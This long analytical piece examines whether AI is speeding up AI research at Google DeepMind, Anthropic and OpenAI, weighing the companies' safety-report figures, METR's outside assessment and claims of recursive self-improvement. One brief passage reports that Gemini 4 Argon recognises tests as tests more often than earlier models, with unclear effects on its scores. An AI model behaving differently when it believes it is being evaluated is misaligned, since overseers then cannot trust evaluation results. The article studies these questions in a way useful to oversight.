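The most informative test came from genetics. Laboratories measure which genes are active in individual cells, but differences between their equipment and procedures can look like differences between the cells. Nearly 300 software tools are designed to remove these distortions. Aygün and colleagues had ERA develop programs using one dataset, then tested them on a public benchmark of more than 1.7 million other cells. Given summaries of nine published methods, ERA wrote versions that beat eight of the originals. The best scored 14% above the leading published method. Much of this gain came from a change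 on the 429th attempt, which combined two existing methods, one for removing differences across the whole dataset and one for matching similar cells between laboratories. Adding the same step to the published program by hand improved that program too.

They then compared several sources of ideas. ERA turned each idea into a program, and they counted how many programs beat everything on the public leaderboard:

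| Source of the idea | Programs that beat the leaderboard |
|---|---|
| Single methods, or no suggested method | 6 of 11 |
| Combinations of two of those methods | 29 of 55 |
| Gemini Deep Research, which writes reports from web searches | 4 of 9 |
| AI co-scientist | 1 of 12 |

The co-scientist had the worst record, even though it specialises in proposing ideas. Combining known methods was far more reliable. Twelve ideas in one field are a small sample, and unusual ideas may be harder for ERA to turn into good code. The co-scientist may also have been aiming for novel ideas, most of which fail. But this is one of the few public tests in which its ideas were scored objectively without experts first choosing the best ones.

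ERA also did well at forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions, with an average error score of 26 for the 2024–25 season, compared with 29 for the combined forecast that the American public health agency coordinates. Aygün and colleagues made these forecasts after the season, using data available in May 2025. The other teams made theirs week by week during the season, so ERA may have benefited from later corrections to the data. Google Research's *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* describes a later model for American retail sales that matched or beat two established forecasts.

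### A workbench for mathematicians

Mathematics has no equivalent of ERA's running score, because a half-finished proof may be nearly right or completely useless. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician organises agents around a project that a mathematician directs. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the system with a variant of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can pass around a corner in a corridor. In the variant, the corridor turns both left and right, and the aim is to prove that no shape above a certain area can get through.

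A coordinating agent first discusses the problem with the mathematician, who approves a question and a list of goals. Other agents then work on the goals in parallel. In the example, one reviews earlier proofs, another designs and writes a program to search for a bound, and a third runs it on many machines at once. Reviewing agents check the results, and margin notes in a shared paper mark any doubts they could not settle. The system also keeps a record of failed approaches so that neither the agents nor the mathematician repeats them.

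Zheng and colleagues report that the co-mathematician solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, in the original FrontierMath Tier 4 set, a record at the time. The Gemini 3.1 Pro model alone scored 19%. Better organisation explains some of this gain, but the agents probably also used much more computing. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, ran the test blind, so this is one of the few figures for Google's research systems that an outside group measured. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay by one of the Tier 4 problem setters, describes the questions as ones that might occupy a professional mathematician or an exceptional graduate student. But someone else has already chosen each question and knows that it has an answer, which is rarely true in research.

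Outside benchmarks, people still guide much of the work. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents in scientific teams, describes how a theoretical computer scientist used Gemini 3 Pro to write up a result over eight rounds of instructions. The model drafted and expanded the proofs, but the scientist had to point out earlier work it had missed and correct a false assumption in one step of the proofs. Gemini saved the scientist a lot of writing, but someone with less expertise might have published the mistake.

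### What carries over to AI research

Improving an AI model involves at least four kinds of work: proposing a change, writing and running experiments on it, deciding which results to trust and pursue, and using the best ideas in a large training run. Google's systems cover some of these more fully than others.

| System | Proposing ideas | Writing and running experiments | Choosing among results | Large training runs |
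|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-scientist in *Nature* | yes | no, people did the experiments | ranks ideas beforehand, and experts choose what to test | no |
| Extended co-scientist | yes | yes, alone only in computer science | people guided the materials and biology work | none reported |
| ERA | yes, mostly from known methods | yes | yes, by a fixed score | no |
| AI co-mathematician | yes, within approved goals | yes, as proofs and code | agents review, the mathematician decides | no |

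Google has published few cases in which it applied these systems to machine learning. The clearest are from ERA, which wrote machine-learning programs for Kaggle competitions and models that label satellite images and predict brain activity in zebrafish. The extended co-scientist's computer science project is also close to this kind of work. But Google appears to have published no case in which the co-scientist, ERA or the co-mathematician changed how Google trains Gemini. It may have kept such results secret.

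Some of the success may carry over to AI research. AI experiments need no cell cultures or chemicals, so agents can run them without a robotic laboratory. Small experiments often produce a score within hours, which suits ERA. Gottweis and colleagues note that the co-scientist is limited by its reliance on freely available papers, because scientists rarely publish negative results. Google could remove this limitation by giving its agents internal records of failed experiments.

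The shortage of computing power limits what this would achieve. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to test 20 ideas a month and one in ten works, so it gets two successes. If an AI system supplies 500 ideas instead of 50 but chooses among them no better than before, the laboratory still gets two. If the system raises the success rate to three in twenty, the laboratory gets three, even with the original 50 ideas. For AI research, the useful measurement would therefore be how often the system's top choices work compared with those of experienced researchers, but Google has not published one. The closest is the leaderboard comparison in genetics, in which the co-scientist's ideas did badly.

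Judging results may also depend on knowledge that no paper contains. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, an essay on AI agents in science, points out that models have textbook knowledge but lack the craft that scientists acquire through years of practice and failure, such as how to get a simulation to run well. People who train large models probably rely on similar skills to work out why a run failed. The chemists in the Molecule.one project could check their ingredients and try again cheaply, but an AI laboratory can't repeat its largest training runs hundreds of times.

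Science projects could still speed up AI development indirectly. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*, published in October 2026, argues that AI companies probably pursue science mainly because it is the best way to improve their models. Unsolved problems are harder than ordinary tests, and those with checkable answers can also provide training material. If Google uses them this way, a project in biology or mathematics could help improve Gemini even if the system never proposes an idea about machine learning.

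## Google DeepMind's October 2026 assessment of its own research

The co-scientist and ERA show what Google's AI can contribute to particular research problems, but not how much of Google DeepMind's own AI research it does. Section 3.4.2 of Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon assesses how far AI has automated the lab's research and whether that research has sped up as a result.

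The assessment fills about five of the report's 217 pages. Google states its conclusions in the titles of two findings, "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and "Some components of AI R&D are getting automated, but humans remain involved". iXBT's Russian news article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* gives the fullest account of the figures behind these findings. It also reports that Google currently rates the risk of AI speeding up AI research as low.

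All the figures are Google's own. The report has sections on independent testing of Argon's abilities in cyber attacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but none on independent testing of the research assessment.

### Most of the code, but few whole pull requests

AI now writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, iXBT reports. Pichai gave almost the same figure for all of Google in April, whereas the research assessment covers automation "within Google DeepMind", as quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi. It's unclear whether Google counted AI-written code the same way both times, and "more than 75%" could mean 76% or 95%, so the two figures don't show whether people at Google DeepMind rely on AI more than Google's other engineers do.

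Production code usually means code that runs in a company's products or internal systems. AI researchers also write code for a single experiment and then discard it. If Google didn't count that code, the percentage excludes much of the programming done in research, and AI's share of that programming could be higher or lower.

The share of pull requests that people at Google handed over completely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April 2026 to 11.9% in September. This is a much stricter measure than the share of code.

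A rough calculation shows how both figures can be right. If all pull requests contained the same amount of code, agents working alone would have written 11.9% of it. To reach 75% overall, AI would also have to have written about 72% of the code in the other pull requests (63.1 / 88.1). A typical change at Google DeepMind would then be mostly AI-written code, with a person still doing part of the work.

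April to September is five months. If the agents' share grows exponentially, its doubling time T satisfies 11.9 / 7.5 = 2^(5 / T), which gives about 7.5 months. But two data points can't show what kind of growth this is, and the answer makes a large difference to when agents would handle half of all pull requests:

| Assumed growth from September 2026 | Agents handle half of pull requests |
|---|---|
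| Exponential, doubling every 7.5 months | around the end of 2027 |
| S-shaped, slowing as the share nears 100% | spring 2028 |
| Linear, 0.88 percentage points a month | spring 2030 |

The doubling time is uncertain. If chance moved the April and September shares by one percentage point each, in opposite directions, the true doubling time could be as short as five months or as long as fourteen. The rise also provides little evidence about Argon, which Google announced on the last day of September. Some staff probably used it earlier, but agents running on older models must have done much of this work.

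### What the other 88% means

iXBT also writes that about 88% of changes still need a person to edit them. That number is probably just what remains after subtracting 11.9% from 100%, and it doesn't support the claim. The remaining pull requests could include some that a person wrote alone and others that a person wrote with autocomplete. Only where an agent wrote a draft and a person then corrected it did AI's work need human edits, and the 88% doesn't show how common that was.

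To find out, Google would have to follow agents' drafts through to the end, as it did in the Google Ads migration. Developers there edited about half of the changelists the model drafted. That was an older model doing a different job, so the share edited could easily be higher or lower for agents at Google DeepMind.

People are also still involved in the 11.9%. *谷歌布林重磅发声*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, says a person must review an agent's code changes before they are merged. More agent-written pull requests could therefore overload reviewers, as happened in the JUnit migration.

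### Half of the research-engineering tasks

Google tested Argon separately on 74 internal research-engineering tasks. Research engineering is the practical side of AI research, such as building the software for an experiment and getting it to run. Argon solved about half of them, according to iXBT.

With 74 tasks, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. This assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of the work, which they may not be. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much AI automates in practice. A test needs tasks whose results can be checked, which excludes much of what researchers do, so the score probably overstates how much of the work Argon can do. The score could also be too low. Zvi notes that Argon identifies tests as tests much more often than earlier models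 did, and that the effect on its results is unclear.

A model that fails half the time can still be useful if its failures are easy to spot, so a success rate alone can't show whether people save time. Suppose a task takes an engineer an hour, and Argon succeeds at it half the time. If describing the task to Argon and checking the result takes 15 minutes, the engineer spends 15 minutes on every task and another hour on half of them. The average is 45 minutes, a speed-up of 1.33. If describing and checking takes 35 minutes, the average rises to 65 minutes, which is longer than doing the task without Argon.

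In 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI interviewed researchers about what it would take for AI to automate their work. Most expected AI research to speed up significantly once AI could solve the engineering tests that existed then (Owen, 2024, *Automation of AI R&D*). Google's suite is a different test, but a model that fails half of it has not solved research engineering, so the lack of a large acceleration in 2026 is consistent with their expectations.

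Google also published a chart of how often its AI succeeds at tasks of different lengths in real work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam reads the chart as showing an 80% success rate on tasks of about nine minutes. He compares this with a prediction based on METR's benchmark, which estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time people take to do it. At the same success rate, the prediction is about six hours, or 41 times longer.

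METR timed its tasks with generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. Even then, a gap of about fourfold would remain. Real requests can also be ambiguous or impossible, and an agent's tools can fail, which are problems that a benchmark avoids. Naam corrected for such problems in his figure for OpenAI but apparently not in the one for Google, so nine minutes may be somewhat too low. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether agents are becoming able to handle longer tasks.

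An 80% success rate is also a demanding standard. An engineer might give an agent a two-hour task with an even chance of success and do something else in the meantime. Nine minutes is therefore best read as the length of task people can delegate with little worry, and agents may be worth using on much longer ones.

### The interviews and the work left to people

Google based much of the assessment on interviews with 12 senior leaders and specialists. iXBT reports that people remain essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out what went wrong in training. Code logs can't show this because they don't record how the team decided what to write.

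Two years earlier, Owen's interviewees also thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. They expected coding to change first, with better assistants and then autonomous agents. Their agreement with Google's staff makes the finding more believable, especially because Owen worked for an outside organisation.

Twelve people is still a small sample for a laboratory of Google DeepMind's size. Even with a random sample, there would be a 28% chance (0.9^12) that none of the twelve knew about a problem known to one in ten employees. Google instead picked senior people, who are well placed to judge how quickly a whole project moves but may code less than junior colleagues and so notice less of what agents have changed. They also can't observe how fast their teams would have worked without AI, so their view on acceleration is an informed guess.

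If choosing directions, designing experiments and diagnosing failures took up 40% of a project's time, and AI didn't speed them up, Amdahl's law would limit the whole project's speedup to 2.5 times. Google doesn't appear to have published an estimate of this share, although the people it interviewed would be among the best able to give one.

### One score from 92 benchmarks

Google used its General Capability Index to find out whether its models were improving faster. The index combines results from 92 benchmarks and 123 models into one score for each model. A single benchmark is a poor guide to progress over several years because early models all score close to zero on a hard test, and once models approach 100%, the test has little room left to measure improvement.

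Indexes of this kind usually estimate how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is at the same time. A common formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how sharply scores rise as models improve. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. With a set to 1, a model one point more capable would score about 73% on the same benchmark, and a model one point less capable about 27%. A computer adjusts all the values of C, D and a until the formula predicts the known scores as closely as possible. Google's own formula may differ in its details.

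The large number of models helps to put the benchmarks on a common scale. If an old model was run only on an easy benchmark and a new one only on a hard benchmark, their scores alone couldn't be used to compare them. A third model run on both shows how much harder the second benchmark is, which makes the comparison possible. Google therefore doesn't need scores for all 11,316 possible pairings of the 92 benchmarks and 123 models.

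The index measures only the skills its benchmarks test. If none of them tests how well a model plans a year of research, an improvement in planning won't raise the score. If Google works especially hard on skills that many benchmarks cover, such as coding, the score may rise faster than Gemini's usefulness does.

### The pace before and after April 2026

iXBT reports that Gemini's score rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards. The new pace is about 1.3 times the old one. In the formula above, again with a set to 1, a year at the old pace would take a model from 50% to about 75% on a benchmark, and a year at the new pace would take it to about 80%.

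The gain so far is small. Over six months, the faster pace adds 0.16 points more than the old pace would have, which is less than two months of progress. Individual models fall above or below a trend, so two or three strong releases close together can make progress look faster by chance. Google tested for this and found that the difference between the slopes was not statistically significant.

A non-significant result means that the data are consistent with no change in pace, but it does not establish that the pace stayed the same. The range of other changes that fit the data depends on the standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance is likely to move it. iXBT gives only the slopes, which differ by 0.027, but the test result implies a minimum standard error. If Google used the conventional 5% level, the standard error must be more than 0.027 / 1.96, or about 0.014, because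 otherwise the difference would have been significant.

| Possible standard error | New pace compared with the old (95% range) |
|---|---|
| 0.015 | 0.97 to 1.62 times |
| 0.03 | 0.65 to 1.94 times |
| 0.05 | 0.22 to 2.37 times |

Google's test therefore can't rule out that progress has become about 1.6 times faster, whatever the standard error was. It could rule out a doubling if the standard error was 0.03 or less, but not if it was 0.05. The data are also compatible with a slowdown, which people who suspect a hidden acceleration tend to overlook.

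The main problem is the short period since April. If Google released six models over six months, and each typically fell 0.1 points above or below the trend (roughly a month's progress), the standard error of the new slope would be about 0.02, even if Google knew the old slope exactly. That is too large to confirm an increase of 0.027. With twelve models over a year, the standard error would fall below 0.008, small enough to make the same increase clearly significant. In October 2026, Google could therefore miss a real 30% speed-up that would be obvious by the following spring.

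The test would have detected a much larger change. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares AI companies' thresholds, gives the example of a model that makes progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. On Google's index, that would put Gemini about 1.1 points above the old trend within three months, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Google's evidence is therefore strong against an explosive acceleration but weak against a moderate one.

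*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also recommends measuring the old trend over a fixed period so that the baseline doesn't move. Google does this in a single comparison by using a fixed date. But its baseline runs up to April 2026 and includes months when AI was already writing at least half of the company's new code. The ratio of 1.3 therefore measures only the change since April.

If Google chose 1 April after seeing the scores begin to rise faster, a standard test would overstate the change's significance. Since the change wasn't significant anyway, choosing the date this way would only strengthen Google's conclusion.

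### Why Argon is above the trend

Argon scored above the trend. iXBT reports that Google attributes this to increased investment and computing power, not to AI speeding up its research.

Some evidence supports this explanation. In October, Pichai told Kantrowitz that Google's cloud business was forgoing short-term revenue because the company was using the computing power to develop frontier AI. Alphabet's spending has also risen. It expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, after raising its forecast in July from $190 billion (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). But data centres take a long time to build, so the July increase can hardly have helped to train a model that Google announced in September.

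Google would need to disclose how much computing power it used for Argon, and how much improvement it would normally expect from that amount, to show that computing power accounts for the whole gap. Suppose that doubling the computing power raises the index by 0.3 points and that Argon is 0.3 points above the trend. If Google trained Argon with twice as much computing power as the trend implies, the extra computing power explains the whole gap. If it used only 1.5 times as much, computing power explains about 0.18 points, and the other 0.12 could come from researchers' better ideas or help from AI.

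Computing power and AI assistance also overlap. When AlphaEvolve finds a faster kernel or a better way to pack jobs onto machines, Google gets more training out of the same chips. An analyst who measured only effective computing power would count the gain as extra computing power, although AI produced it. The gains Google has published are too small for this overlap to affect the analysis much.

The type of model may also matter. In the months before Argon, Google mainly released Flash models, its faster, lighter versions. If those models largely determined the recent trend, a full-sized model would probably have scored above it even if the pace of research had not changed. The release timing would have the opposite effect if the index uses release dates. Pichai told Kantrowitz that Google had taken longer to release Argon than its other models so it could test and deploy it carefully. Each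 month of delay would put a model about 0.1 points lower relative to the trend, so the index would slightly understate Argon's lead.

### Brin's claim of recursive self-improvement

Google presented its safety work on Argon on 13 October in the post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). That same week, it released a video of a round-table discussion about the model. In the video, co-founder Sergey Brin, who returned to Google to work on Gemini, said that the company was starting to get onto the "treadmill" of recursive self-improvement, which seems to conflict with the assessment. According to Jawa Pos' *Sergey Brin Sebut AI Google Memasuki Fase Perbaikan Diri* (2026), an Indonesian report based on Business Insider's coverage, he also described researchers and AI models working side by side on the next version of Gemini.

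The part of Brin's statement about working side by side agrees with Google's finding that AI has automated some of the research. Whether this amounts to recursive self-improvement depends on how strong the effect has to be. If the current generation of Gemini took six months to develop, and each generation helps make the next one 3% quicker to develop, the fourth generation from now would take about 5.3 months. That would be a feedback loop, but one too small to detect in six months of benchmark scores, so Brin's statement and Google's assessment would both be true.

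Brin also suggested that development was speeding up, and cited the Flash models released before Argon as evidence. The assessment gives him only limited support, because although the index has risen faster since April, Google can't distinguish the change from chance. Small models can also improve quickly for other reasons, such as training on a larger model's answers. Brin expected Google to be a couple of models further on by the time people saw the video, and according to Jawa Pos, employees were already testing one of Argon's successors, Gemini 4 Carbon. This shows that Google had more models on the way, but not how much AI had helped to develop them.

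Vihan Jain, who leads work on recursive self-improvement at Google DeepMind, suggested a more concrete sign. iXBT quotes a post in which he wrote that the process enters a faster phase when the team that refines a trained model asks for a larger allowance of Argon instead of more chips. Such a request would mean the team expected more from Argon's help than from running extra experiments of its own. Argon also needs chips to run, so the team would be choosing a different use for scarce computing power. Google could test which use helps more by comparing what similar teams achieve with each.

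Other researchers seem to have a stricter standard than Brin for what counts as recursive self-improvement. The think tank Gladstone AI interviewed specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for a report published that week. According to iXBT, the specialists expected recursive self-improvement to begin in earnest within three to twelve months, which implies that it had not yet done so.

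Brin's statement and the safety report may differ partly because they served different purposes. Brin was speaking in a promotional video and had reason to make Argon sound impressive. Google DeepMind had reason to be cautious about announcing an acceleration in the safety report, since reaching the acceleration threshold would bring stricter security and an additional safety case.

### Outside criticism and a later claim from Google

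Zvi welcomed the length of the safety report but found it frustrating because he often couldn't tell what its scores meant. He also accused Google of choosing which older model to compare Argon with on each test so that Argon always came out ahead. His clearest example is about flattery, not research. The research index would be harder to manipulate this way because it places all the models on one scale.

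Zvi's more serious objection is to "holistic" assessments, in which a company runs many tests and then forms an overall judgment. He thinks this works at a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely at one that only wants to look safe. The objection applies to Google's first finding, because Google decided which staff to interview, which months to compare and whether the result counted as significant acceleration. However, he considers the practical decisions of the three leading laboratories reasonable so far.

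Naam criticizes forecasters who expect AI to automate research soon. He treats Google's chart of real tasks as evidence that AI is much less useful inside a laboratory than benchmarks suggest, and he credits Google with starting to follow OpenAI's example in publishing such data. He may be inferring too much from one chart, but its low success rates on longer tasks fit Google's finding that research hasn't sped up much. Naam notes that METR has examined internal data at Anthropic, but nobody outside Google appears to have checked Google's assessment in a similar way.

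Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August, has since made a stronger claim. In an interview published on 30 November, he told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement explained the faster pace of development and the gains in performance, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). He added that human oversight would remain essential. If he meant to include Argon, his explanation contradicts the safety report, which attributed Argon's unusually high score to investment and computing power.

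He may have had newer models in mind. *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* (Dent, 2026) reported on Carbon's release at the end of October, and Google followed it with Hydrogen and Neon. AI could have contributed more to these models than to Argon. But Kavukcuoglu also listed Google's computing infrastructure and its own chips among its advantages, and neither Mint nor Mathur reports a measurement that separates the effect of the infrastructure and chips from that of AI.

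The number of model releases doesn't measure research speed, because a company can release several versions from the same underlying research. Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, and it replaced Argon soon after customers had got used to that model. Google designed the last three for different purposes: Carbon for the hardest long projects, Hydrogen for quick everyday work, and Neon for a balance between them. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, described Neon's gain over Carbon as small.

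Adding the scores of the new models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, to Google's own test would extend the period since April from six months to almost eight and make the new slope more precise. Google doesn't appear to have published an updated comparison, so Kavukcuoglu's explanation is supported only by his own statement.

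## The same signals at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI publish many of the same kinds of figures as Google, and Anthropic has also let an outside organisation examine its internal data. Comparing the three companies helps show whether a high share of AI-written code, or agents that succeed at more tasks, coincides with faster progress.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Its staff had worked with Anthropic's data since 12 August. According to the list Zvi reproduces, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys, counts of code and pull requests, and spending on agents. They also interviewed about 15 people.

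This was far more than outsiders have seen at Google, but it had limits. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also turned down a few requests for data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

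METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is a judgment, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence of acceleration at Anthropic is a score the company calculates from many benchmarks, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic hasn't released.

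The estimate varies at least as much with the choice of method as it does by chance. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, so AI would be speeding up its progress about 1.7 times (2 / 1.2). The same calculation gives speedups of 1.2 times at the low end of METR's range and 2.1 times at the high end. These figures exclude any help AI was already giving before October 2025.

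Anthropic's own staff gave much higher numbers in informal Slack polls, estimating that with the newest internal model they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its broad conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing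 the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

The 80% estimate is therefore much harder to assess than the 1.9, because readers can see which index produced the 1.9 but can't see most of METR's reasons for crediting AI. Even the people who saw all the evidence were unsure, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

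METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

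Anthropic's public statement may have been true, but it gave readers the wrong impression of how close the figure was. Google found no "significant" acceleration, but its result could have been similarly close.

Staff opinions need the same caution. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Google's assessment relies on interviews with only 12 people.

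### More code at Anthropic

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Google's AI-written share was about 75% in April. If that share predicted the pace of progress, the two companies should have accelerated by similar amounts.

Anthropic also published a figure for the amount of code, which Google hasn't done. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If AI wrote 87.5% of the 2026 code, people were still writing as much per day as before.

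Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to estimate how writing eight times as much code affects research output. Every model implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The estimate assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. This is doubtful because AI may write longer code for the same job. Kwa presents the estimate as his own opinion and says that some colleagues disagree.

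### OpenAI's agents at work

OpenAI has published more detail than Google or Anthropic about what its agents can do. *Research acceleration*, its report of 18 November 2026, estimates how often the agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

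Success also depends heavily on the type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article:

| Type of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
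| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Agents do best where they watch a process or look something up, and worst on some of the difficult engineering.

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Suppose agents do only two jobs, monitoring training runs and writing serving code, and succeed at each at the rates above. If monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of their tasks, their overall success rate rises from 36% to 57%, even though they haven't improved at either job.

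OpenAI researchers are using agents much more. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* cautions that such figures don't by themselves show that science is progressing faster.

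People still supply most of the main ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, said people came up with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers working on later training stages and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea.

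### How fast OpenAI's models are improving

On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate, which starts in late 2024, is 14 points a year. The first rate is about 1.17 times the second, but they come from different versions of the index and cover different periods, so the ratio doesn't measure a change at OpenAI over time. Even if the rates were comparable, the difference would be small for a period in which agents' success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled.

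OpenAI has since published a different measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then a huge improvement up to GPT-6.2.

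A company's apparent acceleration can depend greatly on which measure it chooses. OpenAI's models barely improved on perplexity and then improved sharply, while scores on the capabilities index rose steadily for years. Both can be accurate, because much of the progress before 2026 came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer, which perplexity doesn't capture. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the perplexity graph is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

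### The three companies side by side

| Company | AI's share of code | Agents' success | Change in the pace of progress | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 75% of new code, April 2026 | about half of 74 research-engineering tasks | 1.3 times since April 2026, not statistically significant | Google |
| Anthropic | over 80% of merged code, May 2026 | no comparable figure | about 2 times since October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3) | Anthropic for code, METR for progress, using Anthropic's data |
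| OpenAI | no comparable figure | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, October 2026 | 16.4 points a year, against Epoch's 14 | OpenAI, with Epoch's estimate for comparison |

The code shares cover different sets of code, and neither company has published its full counting rule. The success rates were also measured differently. Google gave a model a fixed set of tasks, so it can repeat the test with the next model. OpenAI estimated success on the work its researchers chose to give to agents, which is closer to real use but changes from month to month. Google's tasks could be much easier or harder than OpenAI's, so similar success rates don't show that the agents are equally capable.

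In the progress column, Google and METR each compare a company's pace before and after a date, but the dates are six months apart. OpenAI's figure doesn't include an earlier pace for comparison. Google's and OpenAI's indexes use different units, so only the ratios can be compared, and those depend on the choice of benchmarks and models.

Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, but the table doesn't support inferring the pace of progress from code share. Google and Anthropic have similar code shares but different estimates of acceleration.

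### Why Google and Anthropic report different accelerations

AI may help Anthropic more than it helps Google. Google's tools seem to have lagged in the spring, when some Google DeepMind staff had permission to use Anthropic's coding agent. Argon didn't arrive until the end of September, and agents handled only 11.9% of Google's pull requests on their own that month. Anthropic's researchers had been working with a series of internal models that outsiders couldn't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October.

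The other possibility is that Google and METR measured similar changes in different ways. If a laboratory's pace doubled in October 2025 and stayed at that level, METR's method would give a ratio of 2. Google's method would count the six fast months before April 2026 as part of the old pace. If the "before" period covered one year, the old pace would average 1.5 times the original pace and the ratio would be 1.33, almost exactly Google's result. With a two-year "before" period, the ratio would be 1.6.

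Including unreleased models raised Anthropic's figure from 1.7 to 1.9. If Google's index contains only released models, it would miss the newest part of any acceleration. Google also had half as many months of data after its chosen date as Anthropic did. Its test couldn't rule out a speed-up of 1.6, and perhaps not one of 1.9.

METR warns that Anthropic's pace before October 2025 may have been unusually low, which would also exaggerate the contrast. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's later acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute as the cause. Companies also spend money on staff, experiments and running agents, and an economist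 could count the cost of running an agent as an input, while METR would count the agent's work as help from AI.

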